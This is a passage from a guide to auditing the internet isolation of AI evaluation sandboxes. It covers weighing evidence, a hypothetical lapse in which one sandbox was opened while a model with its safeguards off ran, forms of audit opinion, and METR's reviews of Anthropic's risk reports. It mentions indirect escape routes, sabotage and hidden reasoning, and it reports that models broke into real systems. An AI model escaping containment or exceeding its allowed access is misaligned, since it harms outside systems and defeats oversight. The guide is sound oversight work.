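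METR's record is somewhat reassuring. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic continued to work with METR and gave it wider access. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

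These examples show that METR is willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, but not how often it softens them. As a small, well-known nonprofit with its own donors, it is also better able to resist pressure from a company than an ordinary firm that needs the contract. An auditor can reduce this pressure by agreeing to a fixed term of several years that the company cannot end because of a finding. The auditor would then gain nothing by being lenient in the first year, though she might still think about renewal in the last.

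## Weighing the evidence and wording the conclusion

After the fieldwork, the auditor has policies, diagrams, interview notes, test results and logs, some of which may conflict. She has to decide how much weight to give each item, how serious any failure was, and what she can honestly write.

### Evidence that shares a source

When a policy, a network diagram and an interview all indicate that a sandbox is sealed, their agreement often adds little evidence because they come from the same few people. The control owner may have written the policy, his team may have drawn the diagram from it, and he may then have described both to the auditor. If he misunderstood the network, all three will contain the same mistake.

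The auditor can avoid treating related evidence as independent by noting who produced each item and what they relied on, then counting origins instead of documents. Formal methods have the same weakness. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to calculate confidence in a claim from the evidence beneath it. Some of its formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue in practice, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model.

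### A worked example with assumed numbers

Evidence is strong if it is much more likely to appear when a control works than when it doesn't. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for building and judging assurance arguments, similarly weighs evidence by how well it separates a claim from its counterclaim. A written policy is weak evidence that a sandbox works, because providers with faulty sandboxes usually have one too.

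Suppose the auditor starts out 70% confident that a control works. Every number in this example is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. She updates her confidence with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the control works ÷ chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

Confidence of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33.

| Evidence | Chance if the control works | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
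|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy requires the control | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 72% |
| A reassuring interview | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 76% |
| A passed direct test | 98% | 10% | 9.8 | 97% |

The policy and the interview together raise her confidence by only six points. If she had used only the test, she would have reached 96%.

Even that six-point increase is too large, because the calculation treats the policy and the interview as independent. If the control owner wrote the policy, he will probably repeat it whether or not the control works, so her confidence should stay close to 72%. The error grows with each additional interview. Treating ten reassuring interviews as independent would raise her confidence from 70% to 93%, even though no one had tested a sandbox.

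Unfavorable evidence changes her confidence more than favorable evidence does. Under the same assumptions, 15% of faulty controls and 5% of working ones have no policy, so a missing policy would lower her confidence from 70% to 44%. If the policy and interview were good but the control then failed a test, her confidence would fall from 76% to about 6%.

The result depends heavily on the 10% chance that a faulty control passes the test. If the likely fault is an indirect route through an internal server and the test covers only direct connections, a faulty sandbox might pass 60% of the time. A pass would then raise her confidence only from 76% to 83%.

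An audit usually covers several claims, and *Assurance 2.0* multiplies the confidence in each to get the confidence in the whole. Three claims at 97% give an overall confidence of about 91%. If the auditor is only 70% confident in one of them, perhaps because she hardly looked at credentials, the total falls to 66%. An afternoon spent on credentials would then raise the total more than another week on the network block.

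These numbers are for planning and for checking her own reasoning, and she should leave them out of the report. The IAASB notes in ISAE 3000 that a level of assurance can't ordinarily be quantified, and a printed "97%" would look like a measurement.

### A completed evidence table

The hypothetical control is "evaluation sandboxes have no internet access". The full criterion is that whenever a model is running, its sandbox blocks every outbound connection, direct or indirect, except to approved destinations. The audit period is January to June 2026, and the auditor tests the control in September.

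| Source | What it shows | Weakness | What corroborates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation policy | Leadership required the block throughout the period | It isn't evidence that anyone complied | Minutes that record the approval |
| Network diagram | The designers intended no route out | The control owner's team drew it from the policy | The exported template settings |
| Interview with the control owner | He believes that nobody lifted the block | He wrote the policy, and may not hear about every change | Nothing so far |
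| Settings of all 400 environment templates, which the auditor exported | Every template had the block in September | They omit changes that engineers make by hand to a running sandbox | Her connection attempts |
| Template change history | Nobody loosened a template from January to September | It omits the same changes by hand | Dated backups of the templates |
| Connection attempts from 65 sandboxes | Every unapproved attempt failed, including those through internal servers | They cover one day and the routes she tried | The network log, which recorded every attempt |
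| Network log from outside the sandboxes | In conflict with the rest: one sandbox reached an unapproved address on 11 June | It doesn't show who opened the connection, or why | Hourly test events, which show that the log was working |

### Resolving the conflict

Six rows suggest that the block held and one, the log, suggests that it didn't. The auditor shouldn't decide by counting rows, because most of the six are compatible with the log. The policy could have required the block, the templates could have stayed unchanged and the September tests could have passed even if an engineer had opened one running sandbox in June. Only the control owner's answer directly contradicts the log, and he was relying on what colleagues had told him.

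To make sure she has read the log correctly, she first checks that its clock was right, that the address belonged to an outside system, and that the address wasn't on the approved list on 11 June. Then she looks for a record that would distinguish a real lapse from a logging error. The best one is the change history of the live network rules, which is separate from the history of the templates.

In this example, the live history shows that an engineer lifted the block on one sandbox on 11 June and restored it late on 12 June. The engineer confirms that he was installing software, and the control owner says he didn't know. The job log shows that a model with its safeguards off ran in that sandbox for 40 minutes on 12 June. The network log shows no outbound connections during those 40 minutes.

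*ASAE 3150 Assurance Engagements on Controls* (2022), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), has the most detailed rules for weighing the evidence and wording the conclusion, and it has no direct international equivalent. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) based its own version, *SAE 3150 Assurance Engagements on Controls* (2015), mainly on the Australian text. Under the Australian standard, an auditor may treat a failure in a sample as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made her highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. The same caution makes sense before calling this failure a one-off, although the auditor found it in a full log rather than a sample. She therefore searches six months of live rule changes and outbound connections for every evaluation sandbox and finds no other lapse.

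If the provider had kept no history of live rule changes, the conflict might have remained unresolved. She could not then have ignored the log just because more pieces of evidence contradicted it. She would have had to report an apparent failure, or a gap in the evidence, and let it affect her conclusion. ISAE 3000 also requires her to document how she dealt with any information that is inconsistent with her final conclusion on a significant matter.

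### How serious the finding is

In the AUASB's terms, the June lapse is a deviation in operation, not a deficiency in design. Under a related AUASB standard, for companies that provide services to others, auditors also consider whether the people who applied a manual control had the competence and authority to do so. If two engineers approved the June change but neither had authority over that sandbox, the approval control failed too, even if the record looks complete.

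The auditor then decides whether the finding is material and whether it is pervasive. A finding is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. A pervasive finding has broader effects, for example defeating a significant share of the objectives under audit with no adequate control to compensate. The AUASB's factors include the importance of the control, the cause and frequency of the failure, and how much activity it exposed or could have exposed.

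The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on AIS-13 has no severity scale, so the auditor and the provider should agree one before testing. For the network block, it could work like this:

- A minor finding is one that exposed nothing, such as an approved change to an empty sandbox that an engineer recorded a day late.
- A material finding is one in which a model ran, or could easily have run, in an open sandbox, as in June.
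- A material and pervasive finding is one that affected many sandboxes or much of the period, such as an open connection in a widely used template.

The model made no outside connection during its 40 minutes in the open sandbox, but the finding still isn't minor, because the block was off and the provider was lucky that the model didn't try to connect.

A second control can reduce the severity of a deficiency if the auditor has tested that control. Suppose a live monitor would have ended the run at the first outside connection. If the audit's objective is to prevent harm to outside systems, the monitor may partly make up for the sandbox's missing block on outside connections. If the criterion is the block itself, the monitor doesn't help, because the sandbox still allowed those connections. The AUASB makes the same exception, saying that an auditor who has to conclude on a specified control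 can't rely on a different one instead.

### The forms of opinion

The assurance standards set out a small number of possible conclusions. The wording below adapts the AUASB's forms for a sandbox audit that gives reasonable assurance, the higher of the two assurance levels.

| Form | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design at a date | The auditor judged the design but did not test how the control ran over time | "As at 30 June 2026, the network block was suitably designed to keep evaluation sandboxes off the internet." |
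| Operation over a period | She tested the control throughout the period and found nothing material | "The block was suitably designed and operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June 2026." |
| Qualified | A failure or a gap in the evidence is material but confined | "Except for one sandbox on 11 and 12 June, the block operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June 2026." |
| Adverse | Failures are material and pervasive | "The block did not operate effectively from 1 January to 30 June 2026." |
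| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could hide failures that are material and pervasive | "We could not obtain network logs for the period and express no opinion on whether the block operated effectively." |

An opinion on design alone suits a sandbox that engineers haven't started using. If the sandbox has been running for a year, the AUASB expects the auditor to ask whether such an opinion has a logical purpose or would mislead its readers. A provider that wants only the design examined may know that the sandbox would fail a test of how it operates.

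An opinion on whether controls operated effectively ordinarily covers at least six months. If the provider proposes a shorter period, the auditor considers whether the provider chose the dates to avoid a known failure. She also can't test an important control less this year just because it passed last year. If the design of the controls has material and pervasive deficiencies, she doesn't test their operation, because readers could take "operated effectively" as approval of a control that could never have worked.

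The June lapse leads to a qualified opinion. The auditor has to explain why she qualified it and how the lapse affects the remaining risk, or state that she can't determine the effect. She could write that a model with its safeguards off ran for 40 minutes in a sandbox with an open connection, and that the network log shows no outside connection during the run.

The same scale applies to gaps in the evidence. If the logs are missing for two weeks in February, a qualified opinion may be enough. If they are missing for the whole period, the auditor declines to conclude on how the controls operated, though she may still be able to give an opinion on their design. The AUASB advises against using a disclaimer to list the work she did, because a long list could distract readers from her lack of a conclusion.

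A provider sometimes creates a gap in the evidence through the contract, for instance by offering policies and interviews but no logs. If the auditor knows beforehand that she would have to disclaim a conclusion, the AUASB requires her to decline the engagement unless the law obliges her to accept it. Otherwise the provider could announce that it had "completed an independent audit", and few people would read the disclaimer.

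Evidence can also be missing because the auditor started late. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and an auditor who starts then can't watch a control operate in 2026. One of the AUASB's model disclaimers covers an auditor appointed after the period has ended. Secure logs could supply much of the missing evidence for an automatic network block, but if a manual check left no record, nothing can replace having watched it.

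ISAE 3000 allows one report to contain a separate conclusion for each aspect of the subject, at different levels of assurance. The auditor could give reasonable assurance on the network block, limited assurance on credentials and no opinion on a contractor's machines. Separate conclusions are more useful than a single one vague enough to cover all three.

### METR's separate grades

In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR gave an overall view and also graded each major claim on whether the information behind it was adequate, how rigorous the reasoning was, and whether METR agreed with it.

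Information and reasoning each had three possible grades. "Sufficient" meant METR found no issues or only minor ones. "Non-critical" meant at least one significant issue that did not significantly affect the report's key conclusion. "Critical" meant an issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion.

METR gave no claim a "critical" grade. It agreed with Anthropic's main claim, that Claude Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk, but graded both the information and the reasoning "non-critical". For example, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR only "mostly" agreed with two supporting claims: that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

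This format lets readers see when a conclusion is probably right but poorly supported. Suppose a provider argues that its sandboxes had been sealed since January because they passed a test in September. The auditor might check the logs herself and agree with the conclusion, but still grade the provider's reasoning as weak. A plain pass would hide that weakness, and the provider might use the same argument next year, when the conclusion could be wrong.

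However, neither scale has a natural grade for a claim that the reviewer couldn't check, because "critical" implies disagreement. Sandbox auditors should add an "unable to determine" grade. The grades also don't replace an opinion on whether a control operated, because METR was reviewing an argument about risk, not testing a control against a criterion.

METR's final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR disclosed both sets of figures. An auditor should do the same so that readers can tell a provider that had few problems from one that fixed its problems during the audit.

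### What the report must disclose

A reader needs enough detail to see what the conclusion rests on. For sandboxes, the report should include:

- the scope, meaning the environments, the dates, the criteria and who chose them;
- the exclusions, such as a contractor's machines or controls that the auditor did not test;
- the sample, with its size, the size of the population, the method of selection and every deviation, including those that did not change the conclusion;
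- any access that the provider refused or limited, any redactions, and whether the provider reviewed the text before publication;
- the events that would end the report's validity.

If the auditor uses the AI Assurance Level scheme, the level belongs here too. METR's disclosure is a good model for reporting a provider's review before publication. METR explained that Anthropic had reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement, that both understood the review was meant to protect confidential information, and that Anthropic had changed nothing.

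A public version can leave out network addresses and unrepaired faults, but it should still cover everything on the list above, at least in general terms. For example, it can include the sentence "The provider did not give us access to one group of evaluation environments" without telling an attacker anything useful.

### Events that end a report's validity

Traditional assurance reports include a warning that controls may become inadequate after the period they cover. Brundage and colleagues point out, however, that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding in an AI audit state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

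Readers should stop applying a sandbox report to the present after events such as the introduction of new sandbox software, a move to another cloud company, a new contractor, or a model with much stronger hacking skills. An opinion on January to June is still accurate for that period, but it is no longer good evidence about the sandboxes now in use.

Other events cast doubt on the original conclusion. The provider may discover an evaluation environment that was missing from the inventory, or find that someone altered the logs. Anthropic's review in July 2026 found that its models had broken into real systems earlier in the year. An auditor about to sign a clean opinion covering January to June would have had to reconsider it.

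Under the standards, if the auditor learns before she signs that a condition existed during the period, she reassesses her conclusion. If she learns before signing of a later event that could significantly affect the controls, she makes sure that readers learn of it. She has no duty to keep looking after she signs. The AUASB expects her to consider reissuing the report if she finds out later, but nobody has to tell her. The contract should therefore require the provider to notify her of any event on the report's list and to mark the published report as out of date.

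### Two sample sentences

Suppose the provider's communications team drafts this summary of the hypothetical audit:

> "An independent audit has confirmed that our AI models cannot access the internet during testing."

The evidence supports something narrower:

> "In our opinion, except for one sandbox on 11 and 12 June 2026, the network block on the evaluation sandboxes listed in the appendix operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June 2026."

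The draft wrongly leaves out the June lapse, but it would overclaim even if the lapse had never happened. "Cannot" covers every method a model might try, including exploiting unknown flaws, whereas the auditor tested particular routes and read the logs. "Our AI models" and "testing" extend the claim to contractors' machines and to any environment missing from the appendix. Because the sentence gives no dates, it also seems to apply to whatever model the provider is testing when someone reads it.

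The auditor's sentence is harder to quote in an advertisement, so the provider may prefer to publish its own summary. If that summary appears in the same document as her report, the AUASB requires her to read it and respond to any inconsistency. She may also ask the provider to remove or rewrite promotional claims that nobody could reasonably substantiate. A press release or social media post could fall outside that rule, so the contract should require the provider to quote her conclusion in full, including the exception, wherever it mentions the audit.
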